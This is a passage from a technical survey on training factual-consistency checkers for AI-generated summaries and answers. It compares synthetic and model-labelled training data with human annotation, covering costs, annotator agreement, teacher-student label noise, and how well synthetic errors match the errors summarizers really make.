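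which is smallest when f equals p. The claim above therefore pulls the checker towards 0.28 and not all the way to 0.

They tested the checker on nine human-labelled datasets from TRUE, a benchmark of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. The measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a checker scores a random consistent example above a random inconsistent one. It needs no cutoff, and random guessing scores 50 out of 100. The three labellers averaged 80.0, 81.4 and 80.3, compared with 84.8 for the checker trained on their votes. On the XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, the checker scored 83.0 and its best labeller scored 73.5.

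The elaborate voting contributed little to this improvement. When Wu and colleagues averaged the three scores instead, the trained checker still got 83.9, and three more complex labelling models did worse than averaging. Rounding the labels lowered the score by 0.2 points, and keeping the uncertain claims lowered it by 1.1. Without the NLI training beforehand, the score fell to 68.5. The choice of outputs also mattered. Training on summaries alone gave 84.6, but training on dialogue alone gave 77.8, below the starting model. Wu and colleagues blame the low dialogue result on the old and rather weak systems that generated the replies.

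### One large teacher

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) replaced the vote with a single teacher model. They trained five T5 models, ranging from "small" to 11 billion parameters, as summarizers on XSum and had each summarize the CNN/DailyMail training articles. The teacher, a 540-billion-parameter language model called FLAN-PaLM, then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each summary could be inferred from its article.

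This produced about 1.4 million examples, of which the teacher labelled 907,899 consistent and 475,563 inconsistent. Small and large summarizers make different errors, and at different rates. By the teacher's labels, 68% of the smallest model's summaries were inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest model's.

The articles need no human-written summaries, though the summarizers were trained on some. A summarizer trained on XSum's reference summaries learns to add material from outside the article, so using XSum should give the data plenty of extrinsic errors.

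Gekhman and colleagues compared TrueTeacher with the methods that alter text by training the same student, T5 with 11 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples from each method, with equal numbers of each label. All the examples came from CNN/DailyMail articles. The table gives ROC AUC when the student also trained on the NLI dataset ANLI. They split one of the five test datasets between the first two columns because it mixes articles from both sources.

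| Data added to ANLI | Tests on CNN/DailyMail | Tests on XSum | Mean of the five datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

On CNN/DailyMail, Falsesum's altered summaries worked as well as real ones for training. On XSum, they lowered the student's score by almost ten points, and TrueTeacher's data was the only data that didn't lower it. The pattern was similar with a much smaller student, T5-base, and TrueTeacher's data raised its mean score from 74.8 to 81.9.

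The XSum tests were easier for TrueTeacher than for its rivals. TrueTeacher's summarizers were trained on XSum, so its student model learned from XSum-style summaries, while the FactCC and Falsesum examples were in the style of CNN/DailyMail. Gekhman and colleagues treat the XSum tests as a new domain for every method, but for TrueTeacher only the articles were new. Its advantage may be smaller on a domain where the summary style is new too.

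In a cleaner test, which covered other languages, a multilingual summarizer wrote summaries of how-to articles in English, French, Spanish and German. FLAN-PaLM labelled the summaries, and a multilingual T5 was trained on them together with NLI data. The trained model was tested on human-labelled summaries in 45 languages. Adding 100,000 English examples to the NLI data improved results in 32 of those languages. Adding the same number spread over the four languages improved results in 35 and raised the overall ROC AUC from 71.6 to 75.3. FactCC's and Falsesum's methods are harder to transfer to other languages, because they depend on tools for finding names or phrases, and many languages lack such tools.

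### Real errors or better labels

TrueTeacher differs from Falsesum in that its summaries came from real summarization models and its labels from a strong model. To test the effect of each difference separately, Gekhman and colleagues relabelled Falsesum's examples with FLAN-PaLM, and flipped some of TrueTeacher's labels at random until about as many were wrong as in Falsesum.

| Summaries | Labels | T5-11B | T5-base |
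| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsesum | Falsesum | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| TrueTeacher | As noisy as Falsesum's | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM | 86.4 | 81.9 |

Either change alone gave most of the improvement. With corrected labels, artificial errors came within about one point of real ones on the larger student, which weakens the case that only real errors will work. The case may be weaker still, because the third row probably overstates the benefit of real summaries. Falsesum's wrong labels follow a pattern, since they occur where its generator failed to introduce an error, and patterned mistakes usually harm training more than random ones.

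### Adapting a checker to one system

Checkers often work worse on a new product than on public benchmarks, because its documents and its answers look different. This is common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question from documents that a search has found. Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-GDA*, adapt a small checker to one such system without labelled training data. They have the system's documents and some of its real answers, but use the answers only as models of style. For each document, they proceed as follows:

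1. A language model sees up to four real answers and writes new claims in the same style. It must keep half of them supported and put at least one unsupported statement into each of the others.
2. A teacher model estimates the probability r that the document supports each claim.
3. Three programs alter the claims: one masks 20% of the words and has a language model refill them, one paraphrases the whole claim, and one deletes a sentence.
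4. An optimization step selects the best claims, old and new.
5. Steps 3 and 4 can then run again on the selected claims.

The alterations are meant to preserve the label, but each one might not. Leemann and colleagues don't ask the teacher to compare the altered claim c′ with the long document again. They have it estimate the probability t that the original claim implies c′, which is an easier question, and update r to

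r′ = r × t + (1 − r)(1 − t).

Each rewrite adds doubt, as it should. If r = 0.9 and t = 0.95, r′ is 0.86 after one rewrite and 0.82 after a second with the same t.

However, the rule has a gap. For example, the bridge article doesn't support the claim "Reed found 14 cracks in the bridge. Alvarez would spend $20 million on repairs." Deleting the second sentence leaves a supported claim. But the longer text implies the shorter one, so t is close to 1, r stays low, and the claim keeps the label "inconsistent" with apparent confidence.

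The selection step gives each claim a penalty and keeps the claims with the lowest:

penalty = d² + λ_d × L(r, y) − λ_u × U.

Here d is the distance in meaning between the claim and the nearest real answer about the same document, L grows as the teacher's estimate r moves further from the label y, and U is the loss of the checker being adapted, which is high for claims it gets wrong. The weights λ_d and λ_u set the balance between these terms. So the step favours claims that look like real answers, have trustworthy labels and are difficult for the checker.

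Leemann and colleagues tested this on four sets of answers and summaries. For each set, the teacher was the best of three existing checkers. The scores are ROC AUC.

| Test data | DeBERTa before | Teacher | DeBERTa after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 78.2 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| RAGTruth, answers | 53.0 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| LFQA-Verification, long answers | 64.5 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
| SummEdits, summaries | 87.6 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
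| Mean | 70.8 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

The student outperformed its teacher on three of the four. It also came close to GPT-4o (88.3) and to the same model trained on human labels (88.5). But when GPT-4o was the teacher, the student averaged only 86.5, below its teacher.

The adapted checker takes about 2 seconds to check 50 claims, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. Each round of adaptation took between 7 minutes and just over an hour on one graphics processor. Finding good settings also required 50 trials per dataset and used between 35 and 143 human-labelled examples, so the method still needs some labels. A company with several products would also need to repeat the process and maintain a separate checker for each.

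Most of the benefit came from the first step, training on the language model's initial claims, which gave 85.8. Adding altered claims at random lowered this to 83.5, and the selection step raised it to 87.8. Leemann and colleagues also tried an even simpler method, in which GPT-4o labelled the real answers and the student trained on those. The student averaged 86.2. Most of Auto-GDA's lead over this comes from LFQA-Verification, which has just 65 test examples. On the other three datasets together the lead is half a point, a small gain for the extra work of generating, altering and selecting claims when real ones are available.

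### Adding deliberate errors to real ones

*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) combines natural errors with written ones. Its checker judges a sentence while a language model is still writing it, so the model can be steered away from an error. An unfinished sentence counts as supported if it could still end in a way that the document supports. For the bridge article, the checker should accept "Mayor" but reject "Mayor Tom Reed".

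GPT-4 marked the first unsupported phrase in each TrueTeacher summary that FLAN-PaLM had labelled inconsistent. Every prefix of the summary that ends before this phrase becomes a supported example, and every prefix that contains the whole phrase becomes an unsupported one. Each label therefore depends on both FLAN-PaLM's verdict on the summary and where GPT-4 located the error.

Harary and colleagues examined the mistakes of a checker trained on this data and found that it missed subtle errors. For example, one article reported that the FBI had charged a woman with trying to join ISIS and that two other people faced separate terror charges. The checker accepted a sentence saying all three had been charged with trying to join ISIS. The researchers then had an OpenAI model write summaries with four kinds of subtle error: an unstated inference, a slightly wrong detail, an emotional interpretation,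 and several facts merged into a false generalization.

Adding these written errors raised F1 for unsupported beginnings from 0.447 to 0.476 on RAGTruth, whose errors are natural, and from 0.775 to 0.781 on SummEdits. The gain on RAGTruth is modest, and the comparison slightly favours the written errors because Harary and colleagues designed them after studying mistakes on RAGTruth's development examples. Still, real outputs contain few examples of rare errors, and a developer who knows which errors a checker misses can write more examples of them.

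### Errors that the student inherits

The main objection to all these methods is that the student model also learns its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher always accepts a certain kind of unsupported inference, every such inference in the training data is labelled "consistent", and adding more data only reinforces the mistake.

A student can average out the teacher's mistakes only if it can't predict them from the text. Suppose that 1,000 summaries contain wrong dates and the teacher mislabels 200 of them at random. The student sees four right labels for every wrong one and learns that a wrong date makes a summary inconsistent. But if the 200 are all the cases where the date is off by one day, the student can also learn to label those summaries consistent.

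TrueTeacher is the best evidence for the reply. Its 11-billion-parameter student scored 87.8 after training on ANLI and a balanced sample of the full dataset. Its teacher, FLAN-PaLM, scored 84.9, and the student beat it on all five datasets. Some of that margin comes from ANLI, which people wrote and labelled. With 100,000 TrueTeacher examples and no ANLI, the student scored 85.2, about the same as its teacher, which is still impressive for a model a fiftieth of the size. Harary and colleagues later got 85.3 from a one-billion-parameter student trained on both datasets.

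The teacher's mistakes were mostly of one kind. Researchers checked 100 of TrueTeacher's examples, half with each label, and found 11 wrong labels. In ten of those, FLAN-PaLM had labelled an unsupported summary "consistent". Gekhman and colleagues tried to filter out such cases by asking FLAN-PaLM whether it was sure of each "consistent" label. This removed 15% of the data and made the labels about five points more accurate, but the student's score fell from 86.4 to 86.0. They suggest that the student was already robust to that much noise. The filter may also have missed the mistakes that mattered, since it can't catch labels that FLAN-PaLM is confidently wrong about.

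Leemann and colleagues used their simple method to train the same DeBERTa student with each of three teachers on the same real outputs, so the teachers can be compared. The scores are mean ROC AUC over the paper's four datasets.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vectara's checker | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| AlignScore | 83.7 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.3 | 86.2 |

The student scored far higher than the weakest teacher but lower than the strongest. Even in the first row, DeBERTa's score on SummEdits fell from 87.6 to 80.5 after it learned from Vectara's checker, though it still scored well above the checker's 59.0.

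Auto-GDA's selection step looks like a stronger safeguard. When Leemann and colleagues flipped half of the initial labels on one dataset, only 10% of the selected claims came from the flipped ones, and the student lost about one point. But the teacher detects the suspicious labels, so this works for mistakes that the teacher wouldn't make itself. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead compare labels from two sources, and discard an example if a strong model disagrees with its existing label. Their eight-billion-parameter checker outperforms GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. They warn that this filter tends to keep easy examples, and add a second filter for diversity.

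On harder material, the student did worse than both its teacher and a student trained on human labels. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,224 answers that language models had based on documents, some of them very long. Trained annotators labelled every sentence. A language model's labels for the same answers were 74.9% accurate. Mistral-7B reached 70.1% when trained on those labels and 72.7% when trained on the human ones. A quarter of the model's labels were wrong, but using them lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, so much of the noise did average out. The student was still less accurate than its labels, perhaps because the dataset is several hundred times smaller than TrueTeacher's.

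If a language model labels the test set, checkers that share its mistakes score too high, and nobody can notice this without human labels. Chen and colleagues also scored their checkers against the language model's labels as if those were correct. A checker that used the same kind of prompt plus three examples then appeared to be 93.0% accurate, when its accuracy on human labels was 73.8%. Mistral-7B trained on human labels scored 68.5%, down from 72.7% on human labels.

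A more capable judge may not solve this. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, and finds that leading models from different families flag correct answers just for including information that isn't in the reference text. Strict checking is often the right standard for summaries, so the finding doesn't apply directly to them, but it shows that several strong judges can err in the same direction.

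Most of these projects did use some human labels. Wu and colleagues chose their voting thresholds on validation data, and Gekhman and colleagues used 1,431 hand-labelled sentences from FactCC to decide which version of the student to keep. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) trains a detector on answers that a language model has labelled, and compares those labels with human annotations. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Chang, 2026) uses no fixed teacher. Instead, a checker and a generator of false claims start from the same model and train each other, and the generator is rewarded for errors that the checker misses. But the checker is first trained on human-labelled data.

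## What human annotation costs and what it buys

Synthetic training data is worth making only if correct labels are hard to get. In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues argued that a large set of careful human labels would be "prohibitively expensive and time consuming", and that cheap ones were too poor to use. They had tried to collect more labels on crowdsourcing platforms, where people are paid for small online tasks, but the workers agreed with each other too rarely. They added that Falke and colleagues had needed 12 annotations per example to reach an agreement of κ = 0.75.

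Collecting twelve human judgements on each of a million examples would exceed almost any research budget. Whether this rules out human annotation depends on what κ measures and on how many human labels a checker needs.

### What κ measures

Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if one label is rare. Cohen's κ corrects for this. If p_o is the share of examples on which they agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance from how often each annotator uses each label, then

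κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of the same 100 claims, and 5 of the flagged claims are the same. They agree on 90% of the claims, but they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance, so κ is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. By a common convention, values from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". Fleiss' κ and Krippendorff's α extend the idea to more than two annotators.

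The figure of 0.75 is the agreement (κ) between merged crowd labels and labels from the researchers' lab, not agreement between crowdworkers. Falke and colleagues had two people from their lab label 140 summary sentences, and collected 14 crowd labels for each one. A statistical model merged the crowd labels, giving more weight to reliable workers. Agreement with the lab's labels was already substantial with three workers and levelled off at nine, with κ at 0.74. Twelve annotations were therefore unnecessary, and Falke and colleagues used nine in their own evaluation.

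### A crowd study with and without highlights

The best data on the cost of a judgement comes from the FactCC project. To test how much FactCCX's highlights would help human annotators, Kryściński and colleagues paid crowdworkers $10 an hour to judge 100 sentences from their test set, half of them inconsistent. Three workers judged each sentence. They ran the task once with the highlights and once without.

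| | Without highlights | With highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per judgement | 224.89 seconds | 178.34 seconds |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' κ) | 0.157 | 0.253 |

The highlights cut the time by 21% and raised κ by 61%. (The paper gives 38% for κ, which is the difference divided by the larger value.) Workers rated the article highlights helpful in 79% of their ratings and somewhat helpful in another 13%. They rated the claim highlights helpful in 64% and somewhat helpful in 17%.

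But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better labels, because a misleading highlight may lead all three workers to the same wrong answer. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights could have biased the workers, so they also asked workers to mark the relevant words without seeing the model's choices. About 65% of the model's highlights fell entirely within the words a worker had marked. This suggests the highlights were often sensible, but it doesn't show whether they made the labels more accurate. Kryściński and colleagues had their own labels for all 100 sentences, but report only speed and agreement for the two groups.

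The labels were weak. By a rough calculation, each worker was right about 70% of the time. If each worker is right with probability a, independently of the others, κ on a balanced set should be (2a − 1)², and here κ was 0.157. A majority vote of three such workers would be right 78% of the time, and a vote of eleven 92%. Real workers tend to get the same difficult claims wrong, so extra votes would help less than this.

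### The price of a million labels

At $10 an hour, a judgement that takes 224.89 seconds costs about 62 cents. The table applies this price to the 1,003,355 examples in FactCC's training set, the 1,434 in its development and test sets, and a hypothetical set of 10,000. It assumes that every judgement takes as long as those made without highlights in the study, and excludes platform fees, rejected work and the researchers' time.

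| Examples | Judgements of each | Hours of work | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,003,355 | 1 | 62,700 | $627,000 |
| 1,003,355 | 12 | 752,000 | $7.5 million |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1,900 | $18,700 |
| 1,434 | 12 | 1,075 | $10,750 |

The first row is a poor bargain even for someone who could afford it, since about 30% of the labels would be wrong.

These prices could be far too high. Falke and colleagues paid 20 cents per summary, or about 7 cents per sentence. Their workers read each article once and then judged every sentence of its summary, and for each summary sentence the interface highlighted the article sentence that shared the most words with it. At that price per sentence, judging every training example once would cost about $72,000, and judging each one nine times would cost $645,000.

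The cost argument rules out a million human labels but not a few thousand good ones. FactCC used a million examples partly because they were repetitive and cost almost nothing. MiniCheck later did far better with 35,000. Kryściński and colleagues also labelled the 1,434 development and test examples themselves, which would take one person about 90 hours at the crowdworkers' pace. They did not test whether training on 10,000 human labels, for example, would have produced a better checker than training on their million synthetic ones.

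Hiring better annotators is a cheaper way to solve the quality problem than using twelve crowdworkers. Two annotators paid $25 an hour each, working at the same speed, would cost $3.12 per example, compared with $7.50 for the twelve crowdworkers.

Crowd labels are more useful for comparing summarization systems than for training a checker. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) paid workers about $15 an hour to judge summaries from four systems, with three workers per summary. Agreement on individual summaries was low (α between 0.04 and 0.31, depending on the dataset and type of question). When 43 workers repeated their ratings a week later, their scores on a five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average. Yet with the better types of question, two separate halves of the workers gave the four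 systems almost identical scores. Random mistakes cancel out when scores are averaged over 100 summaries, but a training set needs a correct label for each summary.

### What the labels are for

Human annotators also decide what a checker should count as an error. The definition of consistency leaves many cases open, such as a rounded number or a true detail that the document doesn't mention. A synthetic method builds these decisions into a swap rule, a prompt or a teacher model, so researchers still test against human labels to find out whether the result matches what readers want. Every major method described so far, from FactCC to FactCG, relies on human labels for its main evaluation.

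Those labels contain many mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four human-labelled datasets and relabelled them with a group of language models. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts decided the correct label without seeing either answer.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Original label was wrong |
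| --- | --- | --- |
| XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC, fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The true error rates may be higher, because nobody rechecked labels on which the models and the original annotators agreed. Even so, the first two measured rates are no better than those researchers found in Falsesum's or TrueTeacher's synthetic data, though the checks differed.

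### RAGTruth and FaithBench

Since 2019, others have paid for annotation that careful. The largest such collection, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), contains 17,790 responses that six language models wrote from supplied material: news summaries, business descriptions and answers to everyday questions. The annotators came from a professional vendor, had degrees in English, communications or a similar field, and earned $25 an hour. Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third reviewed it if their markings differed considerably. They found hallucinations in 43% of the responses.

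The two annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and on the exact words in 78.8%. If both flagged about 43% of responses, chance agreement would be 51%, so 91.8% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.83. This is far higher than individual workers achieved in any of the crowd studies.

Niu and colleagues don't give the total cost. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, estimate that labelling the question-answering part cost roughly $3,000, which looks too low. At $25 an hour, that pays for 120 hours, or 36 seconds for each of the 11,868 judgements. The answers average 119 words, so an annotator would have had time to do little more than read them. Scaled to all 17,790 responses, the estimate comes to $9,000. At the crowd study's 225 seconds per judgement, the whole corpus would have cost about $56,000. Even that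 is less than a tenth of the price of judging FactCC's training set once.

The labels clearly improved a checker tested on the same kind of data. Niu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on about 15,000 of the responses and compared it with GPT-4-turbo, which they prompted but did not train. GPT-4-turbo caught 98% of the hallucinated responses in the test set, but only 47% of its flags were right. The trained model caught 81%, and 77% of its flags were right, giving it an F1 of 0.79 against GPT-4-turbo's 0.63. The human labels evidently taught it what the annotators counted as a hallucination. Its training data also came from the same six models and three tasks as the test data, an advantage it would not have on other data.

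Annotation costs also influenced what went into RAGTruth. To make labelling easier, Niu and colleagues kept only questions about daily life, with three retrieved passages for each, and only a few fields of the business data. Such choices keep labels affordable and accurate, but they leave out the long, technical documents where a checker would be most useful.

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose difficult cases. They took summaries by ten language models and kept the articles on which five popular checkers disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most experts in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries in two rounds, first alone and then after discussion. The first release has 660 summaries, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a larger version with 75 articles and ten summaries of each. Bao and colleagues don't publish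 a cost either.

In the first round, agreement between these experts could be as low as 0. Discussion raised it considerably, partly because annotators had missed errors that others pointed out. The final figures depend on how many kinds of error the labels distinguish. Bao and colleagues separate "unwanted" hallucinations from "benign" and "questionable" ones. Readers would accept benign hallucinations because they are true or follow from common sense, while people may reasonably differ on questionable ones.

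| Labels compared | Krippendorff's α |
| --- | --- |
| Consistent against unwanted, leaving out the other two | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign against unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.58 |

Even specialists who have discussed a case do not always agree, and more money would not remove all of the disagreement. One disputed case is a detail that the source lacks but that may be true, such as the name of a local police officer. RAGTruth's annotators marked such details as hallucinations but tagged them separately so that users can decide whether to count them.

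A dataset can also reach high annotator agreement by leaving out items that people disagree about. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to check claims in short answers against Wikipedia, and kept only answers on which the two models agreed about every claim. This filter removed 39% of the claims. Agreement between two human annotators was κ = 0.80 on a sample taken before filtering and 0.92 on one taken after.

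### Training on a human-labelled benchmark

By 2026, developers could reuse labels that others had paid for. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small language model from Google, on LLM-AggreFact's development examples, together with reasoning that GPT-4o-mini had written for each. As in Rao and Callison-Burch's analysis of the benchmark, they left out the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, leaving 24,100. The trained checker writes a short explanation before giving a verdict.

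ThinknCheck scored 78.1 on the LLM-AggreFact test set, slightly above the 77.4 of the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. But ThinknCheck had trained on examples from the same datasets, labelled under the same guidelines, and MiniCheck had not. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims that is not part of LLM-AggreFact, ThinknCheck scored 64.7 and MiniCheck scored 50.0, no better than chance.

Rao and colleagues credit the written reasoning, because a version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5 on LLM-AggreFact and 21.7 on SciFact. But a balanced accuracy of 21.7 is much worse than guessing, so this version may have failed in some other way, for instance by producing answers that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of reasoning.

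ThinknCheck's filter kept human-labelled examples only where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the label, which probably removed useful examples along with bad ones. In the four datasets that Nahum and colleagues rechecked, the original label was wrong in a little under half of the disagreements, and the models were wrong in the rest. Dropping every disagreement therefore removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes the examples that GPT-4o-mini gets wrong, which a small checker could learn from.

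### Prices of human and model labels

Recent projects allow a direct price comparison. Rykov and colleagues spent about $535 to have GPT-4o mark hallucinations in some 70,000 answers in 14 languages. Dentan and colleagues paid about $50 for two models to label 34,145 claims each, and found that a person labels about 350 such claims an hour. Two other comparisons come from different tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) concerns hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) concerns opinions in text. In the table of prices per example, the first human price rests on the doubtful $3,000 estimate for RAGTruth, and the second assumes RAGTruth's wage of $25 an hour.

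| Task | Human label | Model label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations in answers | $0.51 (two annotators) | $0.008 |
| Single claims in short answers | $0.07 | $0.0007 |
| Hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Sentiment, self-hosted model | $0.55 (three annotators) | $0.0025 |
| Sentiment, GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.55 (three annotators) | $0.36 |

In most rows the model is between 60 and 220 times cheaper than human annotation. The exception is the last row, because GPT-5.2 Pro is expensive and the estimate allows 10,000 tokens per example. A developer who needs the most capable model to judge long documents may therefore save little. With cheaper models, a million labels are now affordable. At the price in the first row, labelling as many examples as FactCC's training set contains would cost under $8,000, which is less than the cost of twelve crowd judgements on each of its 1,434 hand-labelled examples.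 News articles are longer than the examples in that row, however, so they would cost more to process.

Neither column gives the full cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), on the interpretation of "they", reports that crowd labels nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. But the researchers had to pay every worker and kept only the reliable workers' responses, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students were cheaper, at $68.75. The paper also questions whether the price a company charges for using its model reflects the cost of running it.

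Human and model labels can also be combined, with models choosing which examples people should check. When Seo and colleagues searched for wrong labels, they used language models to narrow 1,749 examples down to 344 suspicious ones. Annotators spent about four minutes on each, so one pass took 23 hours instead of the 117 needed to check every example. Two annotators initially agreed on only 52% of the suspicious examples.

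### Where labels are still missing

Annotated data now exists for English news summaries and short answers, but it may not help much elsewhere. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) note that training on more labels often improves a detector on similar data but makes it transfer less well to other domains, models and definitions of an error. A new domain may therefore need its own labels.

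The number of human labels a project needs depends on their purpose. *Peerify* (2026) covers claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, a domain far from news. Models labelled most of the benchmark, and people labelled 300 claims, or 37.5% of it, to check the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels agreed on 90.3% of these claims (κ = 0.87). A few hundred human labels are enough for such a check, even if they are too few to train a checker from scratch.

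Human labels are scarcer in languages other than English. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) has synthetic test sets for 30 languages but human-labelled ones for only five, all widely used. Annotation is feasible where qualified speakers are available. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), two native speakers per language checked errors that had been inserted into model outputs, and their agreement averaged κ = 0.83. Mu-SHROOM, a human-labelled collection that Rykov and colleagues use for testing, covers 14 languages with roughly 100 to 150 test examples in each, but its training examples are unlabelled. Rykov and colleagues checked their own automatic labels by hand only in English.

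The gap is probably widest for the logs of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools and reading the results. Belikova and Rykov point out that an agent may store an unsupported statement in its memory or pass it to other agents, so that one small error spreads. The human-labelled sets they describe consist mostly of answers, summaries and dialogues. Checking an agent's final report means reading the log of what it did, which can be far longer than a news article. If reading time grows in proportion to length, a log of 50,000 tokens would take a person about four hours, compared with under four minutes for an average CNN/DailyMail article. At $10 an hour, one judgement would cost about $40, and 1,434 judgements about $57,000.

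## Whether synthetic errors resemble real ones

Synthetic examples are useful only if a checker trained on them can recognize the errors that summarizers really make. A year after building a checker on low-ranked paraphrases, Goyal and Durrett tested this in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They sorted real and synthetic errors by type, then trained the same checkers on different kinds of data and tested them on real summaries.

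### Sorting errors by hand

Goyal and Durrett compared three sources of training data:

- **Rules.** They took 50,000 examples from FactCC's training set for CNN/DailyMail. For XSum, they made about as many by applying FactCC's rules to reference summaries.
- **Paraphrases.** They generated ten paraphrases of each reference summary and used the lowest-ranked one, which gave 40,000 examples for each news collection.
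- **Human labels.** They used 2,000 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and kept the other 500 for testing.

They sorted errors into four types and divided the first three into intrinsic and extrinsic. The errors below are invented examples based on the Mill Street bridge article.

| Type | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | Inspector Ana Reed found 14 cracks. | Inspector Peter Reed found 14 cracks. |
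| Event | Tom Reed would spend $3 million on repairs. | Ana Alvarez closed the bridge. |
| Noun phrase | The new bridge has 14 cracks. | The wooden bridge has 14 cracks. |

The fourth type covers everything else, such as repeated words and garbled text.

The XSum analysis covered 100 summaries by BART, then one of the best summarizers. Of the errors, 60% were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the article. This was largely because XSum's reference summaries so often add information too. Most of the intrinsic errors came from wrongly combining information from different parts of an article.

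The CNN/DailyMail sentences were those Kryściński and colleagues had collected from ten summarizers. Only 14% of the sentences in the development set contained an error, and most of the errors were intrinsic event errors. These typically arose when a summarizer shortened a sentence or merged two. In one summary, two Delaware boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were actually in hospital elsewhere after a trip there.

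Neither synthetic dataset had a mix of errors similar to the real one. The rules produced few event errors, and almost all of those came from pronoun swaps. The exact proportions are uncertain because the two researchers sometimes disagreed. On 50 summaries that both annotated, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time, and when they had marked the same words, they agreed on the type of error 84% of the time.

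Kryściński and colleagues also studied real errors before writing their rules, and found mostly wrong names, numbers and pronouns. The two studies may disagree partly because they use different categories. For example, the claim that Angela Moore was back home resting, when in fact B.B. King was, contains a wrong name. It also fits Goyal and Durrett's definition of an event error, because it attributes an action to the wrong person. Kryściński and colleagues chose not to separate such cases because finer categories would imply that summarizers reason about text as people do. An entity swap may therefore resemble a real event error more than the category names suggest.

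### Accuracy on synthetic and real errors

Training checkers on each dataset avoids the problem of categories. Goyal and Durrett trained one checker that gives a single verdict on the whole claim, and another that judges each grammatical link and rejects the claim if any link is unsupported. They tested each checker on examples left out of training from the same synthetic dataset, and on real summaries with human labels. The scores for real summaries are balanced accuracy.

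| Training data | Checker | Unused synthetic examples | Real summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail, rules | Whole claim | 96.4 | 72.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail, rules | Links | 95.4 | 76.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, paraphrases | Whole claim | 91.2 | 64.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail, paraphrases | Links | 97.3 | 72.1 |
| XSum, rules | Whole claim | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| XSum, rules | Links | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| XSum, paraphrases | Whole claim | 97.9 | 54.2 |
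| XSum, paraphrases | Links | 97.1 | 53.0 |

Scores fell by 19 to 27 points on CNN/DailyMail and by 43 to 45 on XSum, where the checkers did little better than guessing. More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped much. FactCC was trained on twenty times as many and scored 74.1 on the same CNN/DailyMail test, although it started from an older language model.

Accuracy on synthetic examples is also a poor guide to when to stop training. During training, accuracy on synthetic examples held out from training rose steadily, while accuracy on real CNN/DailyMail sentences fluctuated. Goyal and Durrett used hand-labelled sentences to choose the best version of each checker, so even the scores in the last column depended on some human labels.

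Bad training labels partly explain the XSum results. In both synthetic XSum datasets, reference summaries are labelled consistent, although most contain information that the article doesn't support. The checkers therefore learned to accept the kind of addition that is labelled an error in the test data. Bad labels can't be the whole explanation, because FactCC also did badly on XSum, and its consistent claims come from the articles themselves.

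### What changed with human labels

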